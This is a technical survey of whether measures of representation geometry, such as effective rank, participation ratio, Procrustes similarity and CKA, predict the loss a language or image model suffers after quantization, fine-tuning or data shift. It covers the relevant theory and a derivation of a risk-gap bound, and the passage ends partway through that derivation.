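# Predicting model degradation from effective rank and other measures of representation geometry

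## What the measures are and what they are asked to predict

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and computes its output from them. The features of a few thousand inputs form a table, and each row of the table is a point in space. Together the points form a cloud that may spread evenly over many directions or lie close to a few, and the shape of this cloud is the geometry of the representation. Several research groups have asked whether a single number summarising that shape can predict how well the network performs, and in particular how much performance it loses when someone modifies the network.

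The motive for these measures is mostly practical. Lin and Sun (2026) point out in *PRISM* that a single base language model now comes with dozens of compressed or retrained variants, each of which needs a check before release. For image models, the problem is more often a lack of labels. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to choose between networks on unlabeled datasets. A number computed from features alone would help in both situations, provided it tracks performance.

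Some of the candidate measures, such as effective rank, are single-matrix summaries, which are computed from the features of one model. Others, such as Procrustes similarity, are paired comparisons, which score how well the features of two models match on the same inputs.

### Features, prediction head and risk

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The body of the network produces a vector of $d$ features for each token, where $d$ is 4096 in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Stacking $n$ of these vectors as rows gives the feature matrix $Z$. Papers differ in which vectors they use as rows. Lin and Sun use every token scored in the test. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use only the last token of each text. Garrido and colleagues use one row per image, taken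 from an auxiliary network that is discarded after training. A value of effective rank therefore means little unless the reader knows which layer and which rows it came from.

The prediction head is the final linear map, a matrix $H$ with $d$ rows and one column for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying a feature vector by $H$ gives $V$ scores $v_1, \dots, v_V$, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss on a token whose correct value is $y$ is minus the logarithm of the probability given to $y$:

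$$\ell(v, y) = -v_y + \ln \sum_{i=1}^{V} e^{v_i}.$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. Assigning the right token a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11.

Risk is a model's expected loss over a distribution of data. Researchers estimate it by averaging the loss over a test sample. The risk gap is the absolute difference in risk between a reference model and a variant of it. When Lin and Sun compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version compressed to about two bits per weight, the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 0.366 nats. For an eight-bit version it was 0.0002 nats. Because the gap is an absolute value, a variant that improves on its reference also has a positive risk gap.

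### Summaries of a single feature matrix

The $n$ rows of $Z$ can be treated as points in $d$-dimensional space. The first singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the square root of the largest sum of squared coordinates that the points have along any one direction through the origin. Each later singular value is defined the same way, but only over directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. The list of singular values, in descending order, is the spectrum of the feature matrix.

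Many authors start from the covariance matrix instead. After subtracting each column's mean from $Z$, the covariance is $Z^\top Z / n$, a $d \times d$ table of how pairs of features vary together. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the same directions, and they equal $\sigma_i^2 / n$, where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the centred matrix. The factor $n$ cancels in every formula below, so the two spectra differ only by the squaring.

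The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its nonzero singular values. That count is useless for features, because rounding error alone makes almost every singular value slightly larger than zero. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, a signal-processing paper of 2007, proposed a continuous replacement. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, treat the results $p_i$ as probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy:

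$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank of a matrix is exactly $k$ if $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 if one singular value is much larger than the others. Roy and Vetterli prove that effective rank never exceeds the ordinary rank and doesn't change when the matrix is rotated or multiplied by a constant.

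The participation ratio, common in neuroscience, is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a softer count than rank, because adding one tiny eigenvalue to $D$ equal ones raises the rank to $D + 1$ but barely changes the participation ratio. The participation ratio does depend on the number of rows and on centring. Stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest of them. The spectral exponent is the $\alpha$ for which the eigenvalues roughly follow $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. Li and colleagues find that the feature spectra of language models have this heavy-tailed form. Unlike the other measures, the exponent is larger when fewer directions are in use, because a large $\alpha$ means the eigenvalues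 decay quickly.

If a matrix has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, they sum to 8, and their shares of the sum are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their squares are 16, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 22, so the squares' shares are about 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Measure | Formula | Value for 4, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank on singular values | $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$ with $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | 3.36 |
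| Effective rank on eigenvalues | the same with $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ | 2.28 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$ | 484/274 = 1.77 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \lambda_i / \lambda_1$ | 22/16 = 1.38 |
| Spectral exponent | $\alpha$ in $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ | about 2 |

The exponent here is estimated by eye. An exact power law with $\alpha = 2$ would give eigenvalues of 16, 4, 1.78 and 1, which is close, but a proper fit needs hundreds of eigenvalues and a choice of which part of the spectrum to fit.

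The eigenvalue-based counts belong to one family. In *Effective Dimensionality*, Del Giudice (2020) derives them all from the Rényi entropies, which is equivalent to using the formula $\left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$, where $p_i$ are the eigenvalue shares. Letting $q$ approach 1 gives effective rank, $q = 2$ gives the participation ratio, and letting $q$ grow without limit gives stable rank (a name he does not use). A larger $q$ gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues. The three measures can differ widely on real data. For one correlation matrix of 30 personality scores, measured on 617,180 people, Del Giudice obtained an effective rank of 17.5, a participation ratio of 10.8 and a stable rank of 4.4.

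Effective rank and the participation ratio can also grow at different rates, so conclusions about a network can depend on which one is reported. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained small Llama-style models whose feed-forward layers (the blocks that hold most of the parameters) ranged from one to eight times the width of the embedding. Effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, grew almost in proportion to the width, with power-law exponents between about 0.9 and 1.1. The participation ratio grew more slowly and noisily, with exponents of 0.4 to 0.6. Widening the layers had mostly added directions with little variance, which contribute to the entropy used in effective rank but add almost nothing to the sum of squares used in the participation ratio.

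None of these numbers measures how large the cloud of vectors is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected metaphors on twelve topics from 15 language models and converted them into vectors. Within each model, responses about time were more alike than responses about any other topic. Yet time was one of the two most diverse topics by effective rank and participation ratio, because the small variation among its responses was spread across many directions.

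### Two conventions under one name

The table has two rows for effective rank because papers compute it in two ways. Roy and Vetterli define it for any matrix, so some papers apply the definition to the singular values of the feature matrix, and others apply it to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the squares of those singular values up to scale. Both uses fit the definition, and Roy and Vetterli's introductory illustration is a covariance matrix. Squaring exaggerates the differences between large and small values, so the eigenvalue version is never higher, and in the example it is a third lower.

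Garrido and colleagues compute their measure, RankMe, from singular values, adding a tiny constant to each value's share of the total for numerical stability. Li and colleagues cite them and use the same name, but compute the measure from covariance eigenvalues.

Papers also rescale the measure differently. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) uses singular values and divides the result by the smaller dimension of the matrix. Jha and Reagen use eigenvalues, subtract 1 from the result and divide by the number of dimensions minus 1. For a matrix with four columns and singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first method gives 0.84 and the second gives 0.43.

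Kulkarni and colleagues apply the formula mainly to the weights of the prediction head (their "unembedding matrix") rather than to features. In their models, the effective rank of the head had little correlation with that of the last layer's features. Anyone reporting that "effective rank fell to 0.4" therefore needs to specify the matrix, spectrum and normalisation, and values from two papers are comparable only if all three match.

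### Comparisons of two feature matrices

Let $Z_T$ and $Z_P$ be the feature matrices of a reference model and a variant on identical inputs, so that row 17 of one and row 17 of the other belong to the same token. Procrustes similarity is their normalised overlap after some rotation or reflection $W$ of the variant's features:

$$\Omega_W = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(Z_T^\top Z_P W)}{\lVert Z_T \rVert_F \, \lVert Z_P \rVert_F}.$$

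The trace in the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert Z \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The value lies between −1 and 1. Lin and Sun mostly set $W$ to the identity, which means no rotation. They also report the value for the best possible $W$, where the numerator becomes the sum of the singular values of $Z_T^\top Z_P$.

Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, is

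$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Z_T^\top Z_P \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z_T^\top Z_T \rVert_F \, \lVert Z_P^\top Z_P \rVert_F},$$

computed on centred columns. It lies between 0 and 1, and rotating either matrix leaves it unchanged.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each model's feature matrix to its leading singular directions. It then finds a weighted sum of features from each model such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, and repeats this for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations. Rotating the features or stretching the kept directions unequally does not change the score.

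A small example shows how these measures differ. Let $Z_T$ be the $4 \times 4$ matrix with 4, 2, 1, 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the variant have the same features with the first two columns swapped. Effective rank is 3.36 for both matrices. CKA and Procrustes similarity under the best rotation are both 1, but without rotation, Procrustes similarity falls to 2/22, or 0.09. Whether the swap matters depends on the head. A head fitted to the old column order produces different scores on the swapped features, and no measure computed only from the spectrum can detect this, because both matrices have the same singular values.

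### The changes whose effect is to be predicted

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software divides the weights into blocks, picks a scale for each block and moves every weight to one of the available levels. The GGUF and BitsAndBytes formats in Lin and Sun's experiments round each weight to a nearby level. GPTQ uses sample text to choose the rounded weights so that each layer's output stays close to the original. GGUF also quantizes the prediction head, and damage there does not change the final-layer features.

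Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower task. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, trains fewer numbers by freezing the original weight matrix and adjusting only an added matrix that is the product of two thin ones. For a $4096 \times 4096$ matrix and the rank of 32 that Lin and Sun use, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The harm to predict is usually forgetting, a rise in loss on material outside the new task.

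Longer training can also make a model worse. This happens to the smaller models in Pythia, an open family of language models, towards the end of pretraining, and is known as saturation. The variant in this case is a later checkpoint of the same run.

When data is shifted or corrupted, the model's weights stay the same and the inputs change. Kulkarni and colleagues score their models on programming languages, and Garrido and colleagues take networks trained on everyday photographs and test them on satellite images. The aim is then to compare one model's performance on two datasets. Representations can be compared in pairs if each blurred photograph has a sharp original, but a satellite image has no counterpart in the training set, so only single-matrix summaries or comparisons of whole distributions can be used.

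Studies also differ in when they measure. Garrido and colleagues ask whether a network's effective rank predicts its current accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues ask, among other things, whether the rank of an unmodified model predicts how badly later quantization will damage it. Lin and Sun measure after the variant has been made. A measure's success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed at the other two.

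### Ranking variants and estimating a loss

Most of the studies report a Spearman correlation. To compute it, rank the variants by the geometric measure, rank them again by the measured harm, and correlate the two sets of ranks. Without ties the formula is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of variants and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of variant $i$. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders −1, and unrelated orders something near 0.

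Lin and Sun's score, which combines Procrustes similarity with terms for scale and for the head, ranks six GGUF versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU in order of bit-width, from eight down to two. The measured risk gaps follow the same order, except that the five-bit and six-bit versions are swapped, with gaps of 0.0045 and 0.0049 nats respectively. Two versions are therefore off by one rank each, which gives a Spearman correlation of $r_s = 1 - 12/210 = 0.94$. For all the quantized variants on this benchmark, Lin and Sun report 0.90, although the eleven rows in their table give 0.87.

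A correlation like that depends heavily on which variants are included. Almost any measure of change will distinguish a two-bit model from an eight-bit one. The same table includes four 4-bit versions, and choosing among those is closer to the choice a developer actually faces. Among them the correlation is only 0.2, and three of the four are in exactly reversed order. Four points on one benchmark are weak evidence, but they show how including variants that differ widely in severity can produce a high correlation.

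A score can also rank variants well without measuring how much worse each one is. For the two-bit version, Lin and Sun's score is 267.7, about 730 times the true gap of 0.366 nats. For the eight-bit version, it is 23.0, roughly 100,000 times the true gap of 0.0002 nats. No single conversion rate turns the score into nats, so it can't be used to decide whether a variant loses less than, say, 0.05 nats. Lin and Sun therefore recommend it for ordering variants and diagnosing what changed, not for estimating the gap.

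## What theory says a spectrum can and cannot reveal about risk

Suppose a classifier for two equally common classes maps every input from the first class to the features (1, 0) and every input from the second to (0, 1). Its head multiplies each coordinate by 4 to get the score of the matching class. The correct class always scores 4 and the other scores 0, so the cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + e^{-4}) = 0.018$ nats. The feature matrix has two equal singular values, so its effective rank is 2.

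Suppose a change to the network swaps the two coordinates but leaves the head unchanged. The wrong answer now scores 4 and the right one 0, so the loss rises to 4.018 nats. As with the column swap described earlier, the spectrum stays the same, so effective rank is still 2.

Effective rank can also move while the loss stands still. Give the original features a third coordinate, equal to +1 for half the inputs in each class and −1 for the other half, and let the head give it zero weight. For four inputs, one of each kind, the singular values are 2, $\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$. Effective rank on singular values rises from 2 to 2.96, and the loss stays at 0.018. (These ranks are for the uncentred matrix.)

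Effective rank depends on how much the features vary along each direction, but not on which directions those are. Risk does depend on the directions, because the head gives weight to some and not to others. Effective rank is also unaffected by the overall scale of the features. Halving every feature in the first example leaves it at 2 but raises the loss to 0.127.

Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, prove a general condition for a change in the features to leave the output probabilities unchanged. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the features adds $H^\top \delta$ to the scores, where $H$ is the weight matrix of the output head. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same exactly when all entries of $H^\top \delta$ are equal. A head for $K$ classes is therefore sensitive to at most $K - 1$ independent directions. A ten-class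 classifier with 512 features has at least 503 independent directions along which the features can move without affecting the output, and such movement can greatly change effective rank. A language model usually has more tokens in its vocabulary than features, so this count doesn't show that its output ignores any direction, although some directions still affect the output far more than others.

The coordinate swap raises the loss only because the head stays fixed. Retraining the head on the swapped features would bring the loss back to 0.018. When people reuse a network for a new task, they normally freeze its body and fit a new head, called a readout or probe, to labelled examples. Nearly all the theory that links the spectrum to risk is about this situation.

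### Fitting a new readout to limited data

The spectrum matters for a new readout mainly because labelled data is limited. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) studied regression with noisy labels and more feature directions than training examples. Many readouts then fit even the noise in the training labels perfectly. Bartlett and colleagues asked when the readout with the smallest weights among these still predicts almost as well as the best possible readout.

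Their answer uses two effective ranks, both computed from the covariance eigenvalues that remain after dropping the $k$ largest:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i^2}.$$

When $k = 0$, these are the stable rank and the participation ratio. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) points out that statisticians usually mean $r_0$ by "effective rank", so the term refers to another quantity besides the two entropy-based ones.

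Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $k^*$ the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least some constant times $n$. Provided $k^*$ is well below $n$, the extra error caused by label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \right).$$

Each of the $k^*$ high-variance directions adds $1/n$ to the risk, as in ordinary regression. The model fits the noise in the labels using the remaining directions, called the tail. If the tail has many more directions than there are examples, each direction fits only a little of the noise. This noise hardly affects a new prediction because a new input varies little along any one of those directions.

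For example, with 1000 training examples and a spectrum that has ten directions of variance 1 and 100,000 of variance 0.0001, noise adds $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02\sigma^2$ to the risk, ignoring the constants. If the same total tail variance lies in only 2000 directions, each of variance 0.005, noise adds $0.51\sigma^2$. The stable rank is 20 for both spectra and the participation ratio is about 40 for both, so neither measure distinguishes them. Effective rank computed on eigenvalues does, because entropy gives more weight to small eigenvalues. It is 2000 for the first spectrum and 283 for the second.

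This is probably the best theoretical argument for using effective rank over other measures, but it doesn't mean a higher value is always better. The theorem guarantees that the readout also learns the signal only when $r_0$ is small compared with $n$. A flat spectrum in 100,000 dimensions has the highest possible effective rank, but it falls far short of that condition with 1000 examples. In this theory, a good spectrum has a few strong directions and a long, weak tail. How long the tail must be depends on the amount of labelled data.

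Bartlett and colleagues also worked out which rates of eigenvalue decay meet both conditions as $n$ grows. For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions, eigenvalues proportional to $k^{-\alpha} (\ln(k+1))^{-\beta}$ meet them only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. A much wider range of decay rates works in finite dimensions. Even exponentially decaying eigenvalues meet the conditions if the features also contain a little noise of equal variance in many more directions than there are examples. The proof assumes that the features are linear mixtures of independent components. Bartlett and colleagues note that this assumption fails even for the simplified linear model of a very wide network, so their theorem does not directly cover deep learning.

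### The argument for an exponent near 1

The case for the spectral exponent $\alpha$ builds on the infinite-dimensional result. *α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) argues that $\alpha$ should be neither too large nor too small, and gives a theorem for each claim.

The theorem against large $\alpha$ shows that it slows training. When gradient descent fits a linear readout, the error along each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to that direction's eigenvalue. The slowest direction sets the total time, which grows as $N^\alpha$ for $N$ examples. With 1000 examples, moving from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 2$ multiplies the time by about 1000. The theoretical support against small $\alpha$ is weaker. Agrawal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error for new data that grows with the share of variance in the tail, which is larger when $\alpha$ is small, but a looser upper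 bound does not mean that the error itself is higher. In their simulations of regression on Gaussian features with power-law spectra, the readout generalized best with $\alpha$ close to 1.

The link to Bartlett and colleagues is looser than it may appear. Their theorem doesn't cover an exact power law with $\alpha = 1$, because its eigenvalues (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) have an infinite sum. The sum is finite only with the extra logarithmic factor. Real networks also have finitely many features, and in that case their result allows many other spectra.

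Agrawal and colleagues imagine taking features with an ideal exponent and randomly reassigning the feature vectors among the images. This leaves the spectrum unchanged, but the features no longer relate to the labels. Refitting the readout cannot repair this, although it could repair the swapped coordinates. They conclude that an exponent in the right range is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. "Necessary" seems too strong as a theoretical claim, given how many spectra are benign in finite dimensions.

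Part of the interest in an exponent near 1 comes from neuroscience. *The fractal brain* describes recordings of more than 10,000 neurons in visual cortex, in which the variance along successive components fell with an exponent close to 1. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found a similar exponent in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. A common explanation is that slower decay would make the neural response too sensitive to small changes in the image. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) dispute this in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*. They prove that a population of neurons can encode a stimulus robustly even when the decay is slower, and they derive the exponent from a trade-off between energy use and information. Neither explanation is about accuracy on a particular task,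 so the brain data offers little help in predicting a network's risk.

### Adding the target to the spectrum

Some theories predict the error of a new readout quite accurately, but they need to know the target, meaning the function that the readout has to learn, as well as the spectrum. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived such a formula with methods from statistical physics. Kernel regression fits a linear readout to a fixed set of features, possibly infinitely many, with a penalty $\mu$ on large weights. Let $t_i$ be the part of the target's variance that lies along direction $i$. Without label noise, the expected squared error after $n$ examples is

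$$E = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_i t_i \left( \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + n\lambda_i} \right)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ solve

$$\kappa = \mu + \sum_i \frac{\kappa \lambda_i}{\kappa + n\lambda_i}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{n\lambda_i^2}{(\kappa + n\lambda_i)^2}.$$

The spectrum, the penalty and the number of examples determine everything here except the $t_i$. They set how quickly the readout learns each direction, and it learns directions with large eigenvalues first. The $t_i$ determine how much each direction matters.

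Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, the penalty is 0.9, and there are ten training examples, so that $\kappa$ is exactly 1. The error falls to 0.9% of its starting value if the target lies entirely along the first eigenvector, but only to 90% if it lies entirely along the second. The features are the same in both cases, so no summary of the spectrum could predict this hundredfold difference.

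Canatar and colleagues summarize the match between features and target with a cumulative curve, which shows the share of the target's variance in the first k directions as k increases. They prove that when two targets are learned without noise from the same features and data, the one whose curve is higher everywhere has a lower error relative to its starting value at every sample size. In one experiment, they used the kernel that describes a very wide two-layer network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and, separately, 8s from 9s. The two sets of images had very similar spectra, but the error fell faster for 0s and 1s, and that task's cumulative curve also rose faster. The formula matched both learning curves closely.

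Alignment with the target may also explain why effective rank sometimes rises as networks improve. *More Than a Toy* (2022) compared a ResNet-34, a standard image network, before and after pretraining, using the kernel derived from each version's gradients. It reports that the pretrained version generalized better, although its eigenvalues decayed more slowly and its effective dimension was therefore higher. It attributes the improvement to better alignment between the leading directions and the target, which outweighed the slower decay. A researcher who recorded only the spectra might have wrongly attributed the better performance to the higher dimension.

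### When a more even spectrum raises the risk

Santoso and colleagues isolate the effect of the spectrum in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The underlying factors $G$ are $d$ independent standard Gaussian variables, and the target is $Y = \theta^\top G + \varepsilon$, where $\theta$ is fixed and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The features are $Z = \Sigma^{1/2} G$. The covariance $\Sigma$ stretches some directions and shrinks others, but its eigenvalues are all positive and always sum to $d$. Multiplying $Z$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ recovers $G$, so the features contain the same information about the target for every choice of $\Sigma$.

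A ridge regression with penalty $\mu$ then fits a readout by minimizing the squared error plus $\mu$ times the sum of squared weights. It has unlimited data, so sampling error plays no part. Along direction $i$, the readout recovers a fraction $\lambda_i / (\lambda_i + \mu)$ of the target's coefficient and misses the rest. Squaring what it misses and summing gives the excess risk, the error above that of the best possible predictor:

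$$R = \mu^2 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\theta_i^2}{(\lambda_i + \mu)^2}.$$

A direction with little variance needs a large weight, and the penalty discourages large weights, so the readout underuses it.

To see what effective rank does to this risk, give the first $k$ directions a variance of $a$ and the other $d - k$ a smaller variance of $b$. Moving variance from the first group to the second makes the spectrum more even and raises effective rank, computed here on eigenvalues. It also hurts the part of the target in the first group and helps the part in the second. Let $\eta$ be the share of $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ in the first group. Santoso and colleagues prove that raising effective rank along this path lowers the risk if $\eta$ is below

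$$\eta_* = \frac{k(a+\mu)^3}{k(a+\mu)^3 + (d-k)(b+\mu)^3}$$

and raises it if $\eta$ is above.

With two dimensions, a penalty of 1 and a target along a single direction, the formula gives these values:

| Variances | Effective rank | Risk, target on first direction | Risk, target on second direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.128 | 0.694 |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.207 | 0.309 |
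| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rise in effective rank from the first row to the second increases one risk by 62% and cuts the other by more than half.

The threshold is above one half, though, which favours a more even spectrum. At variances of 1.8 and 0.2 it is 0.93, so a more even spectrum hurts only if more than 93% of the target lies in the strong direction. At 1.2 and 0.8 it is 0.65. A target spread equally over all directions always falls below the threshold, so someone who knew nothing about the task would have some reason to prefer a higher effective rank. But training tends to put variance in the directions the training task uses, so $\eta$ could well be high for similar tasks.

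The size of the effect depends on the penalty, which Santoso and colleagues hold constant as the spectrum changes. With unlimited data, the excess risk disappears as the penalty approaches zero, whatever the spectrum. In practice people tune the penalty and have limited data, so the model shows that the effect can go either way, but not how large it would be for a real network.

### Equal variance as insurance against the worst task

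The same model explains why some researchers recommend isotropic features, which have equal variance in every direction. For targets of a given size, risk is highest when the whole target lies along the direction with the least variance. With total variance fixed at $d$, the smallest eigenvalue is largest when every eigenvalue equals 1. Santoso and colleagues conclude that only isotropic covariance minimizes the worst-case risk. In the two-dimensional example, the worst-case risk falls from 0.694 to 0.309 and then to 0.25 as the two variances become equal.

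Balestriero and LeCun (2025) make a broader argument for isotropy in *LeJEPA*, and they base a method for training image networks without labels on it. They compare two sets of features with the same span and total variance, one with equal eigenvalues and one with unequal eigenvalues. For a ridge readout, they prove that there is always some task on which the unequal features give more bias. For ordinary least squares, they prove that equal eigenvalues minimize the total variance of the fitted weights. For nearest-neighbour and kernel readouts, they identify the isotropic Gaussian as the only distribution that minimizes bias.

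Although there is always some task on which features with unequal variances do worse, they can still do better on the task at hand, as in the column for the first direction above. The least-squares result is about the weights rather than the predictions. Weights on low-variance directions are the least certain, but each one multiplies a small feature, and the two effects cancel in predictions for new data from the same distribution. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that the argument for isotropy holds only in the worst case over all tasks, while natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal variances. They also found that the participation ratio of features trained with LeJEPA was far below $d$ throughout training. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) traces the optimality result to an assumption that unknown tasks favour no direction in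 feature space, and a different assumption about the tasks leads to a different ideal distribution.

### Isotropic features that carry no information

The ridge model assumes that the features contain what the task needs. Santoso and colleagues show that isotropy cannot guarantee this. Let $C$ be a text to recover, and let each input consist of $C$, a Gaussian random vector $U$ unrelated to $C$, and further noise. An encoder that outputs only $U$ produces isotropic Gaussian features. It also gives identical features to two inputs that share $C$ and $U$ but differ in the noise, which is the kind of agreement that methods like LeJEPA train for. Yet the features contain no information about $C$, which the input determines completely. If $C$ is one of two equally likely word orders, no readout can get below a 50% error rate or a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

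An encoder of finite strings has only countably many outputs, so it can't produce an exact Gaussian. Santoso and colleagues add a version for finite strings, in which the covariance is exactly isotropic and the distribution is arbitrarily close to Gaussian. The theorem proves only that such encoders exist and doesn't show that training would find one. It also assumes that the two inputs share the irrelevant vector $U$. If one input is the clean text alone, perfect agreement forces the features to be a function of that text. Unless the features are constant, they then retain some information about the text, but they can still merge texts that the task needs to separate. The same paper's text-recovery experiments test for this kind of loss in trained encoders.

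### Which results apply to a modified model

The results above make different assumptions about the readout:

| Result | Readout | Data used to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped and ignored coordinates | Fixed head | None |
| Benign overfitting | New linear readout with the smallest weights | Limited, noisy |
| Limits on the spectral exponent | New linear readout trained by gradient descent | Limited |
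| Spectrum-and-target formula | New kernel regression | Limited |
| Alignment threshold and worst-case isotropy | New ridge readout, same penalty | Unlimited |
| LeJEPA's case for isotropy | New linear, nearest-neighbour or kernel readout | Limited |
| Features with no information | Any readout | Any amount |

In the ridge readout that Santoso and colleagues call "fixed", only the penalty is fixed. The weights change with every spectrum, so the threshold result does not cover a prediction head with fixed weights.

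Quantization normally involves no refitting, so the theories that favour a particular spectrum do not cover it. They are more relevant to choosing a pretrained network for a new labelled task. They may or may not apply to fine-tuning, depending on whether the head is trained along with the body.

Santoso and colleagues show that the expected log-loss of any readout equals the sum of three terms: the uncertainty that remains given the full input, the information that the features have lost, and the mismatch between the readout's probabilities and the best ones available from those features. In the coordinate swap, the first two terms are zero, so all 4.018 nats are mismatch. Refitting the head can remove mismatch, but a quantized model with its old head keeps all of it. The spectrum does not measure how the new features line up with that head, so a bound on the risk gap has to use the head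 and both feature matrices.

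## A bound on the risk gap from two sets of features

Lin and Sun derive PRISM (Proxy Risk Inference via Structural Mapping), an upper bound on the risk gap between a reference model $T$ and a variant $P$ with the same number of features. For each token, the reference produces a row of features $z_T$, which its head $H_T$ turns into the scores $z_T H_T$. The variant's features $z_P$ and head $H_P$ likewise give the scores $z_P H_P$.

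The variant's features may have changed, or its head, or both. To treat these separately, Lin and Sun imagine a hybrid model that applies the reference's head to the variant's features after some rotation or reflection $W$. Its risk is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z_P W H_T,\, y)\big],$$

and by the triangle inequality

$$|\mathcal{R}_T - \mathcal{R}_P| \le |\mathcal{R}_T - \mathcal{R}_{\text{hybrid}}| + |\mathcal{R}_{\text{hybrid}} - \mathcal{R}_P|.$$

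The reference and the hybrid share a head, so their risks can differ only because of their features. The hybrid and the variant share the features $z_P$, so their risks can differ only because the hybrid multiplies those features by $WH_T$ and the variant multiplies them by $H_P$. The rest of the proof bounds each difference for any choice of $W$.

### How fast the loss can change with the features

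Let $h_j$ be the column of $H_T$ for token $j$ (the token's embedding), and $p_j$ the probability that the model gives to that token. If $y$ is the correct token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_z \ell = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \,(h_j - h_y).$$

The weights $p_j$ add up to $1 - p_y$, which is at most 1. The gradient therefore can't be longer than the largest distance between any two token embeddings:

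$$K_{\text{feat}} = \max_{j,k} \lVert h_j - h_k \rVert.$$

This makes $K_{\text{feat}}$ a Lipschitz constant, meaning that moving the features by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $K_{\text{feat}}\, r$ nats.

The constant $K_{\text{feat}}$ is 2.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and ranges from 0.93 to 3.46 across the seven models of similar size that Lin and Sun measured. A more routine argument would use $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest singular value of the head, which is 133.8 for Llama, or 51 times as large. That singular value tends to grow with the vocabulary. It also depends on any vector that all the embeddings share, even though such a vector adds the same amount to every score and so doesn't change the softmax output. The distances between embeddings avoid both problems. $K_{\text{feat}}$ is still an extreme value, set by the most distant of the roughly 8.2 billion pairs that Llama's 128,256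 tokens form.

Averaging over tokens gives a limit of $K_{\text{feat}}$ times the mean distance between $z_T$ and $z_P W$. A mean is never larger than the corresponding root mean square, so

$$|\mathcal{R}_T - \mathcal{R}_{\text{hybrid}}| \le K_{\text{feat}} \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n} \lVert Z_T - Z_P W \rVert_F^2}.$$

### Splitting the distance into scale and shape

Write $\rho_T$ and $\rho_P$ for the root-mean-square lengths of the two models' feature vectors, so that $\rho = \lVert Z \rVert_F / \sqrt{n}$. Expanding the square, and using the fact that $W$ does not change any lengths, gives

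$$\tfrac{1}{n} \lVert Z_T - Z_P W \rVert_F^2 = \underbrace{(\rho_T - \rho_P)^2}_{\text{scale}} + \underbrace{2 \rho_T \rho_P (1 - \Omega_W)}_{\text{shape}},$$

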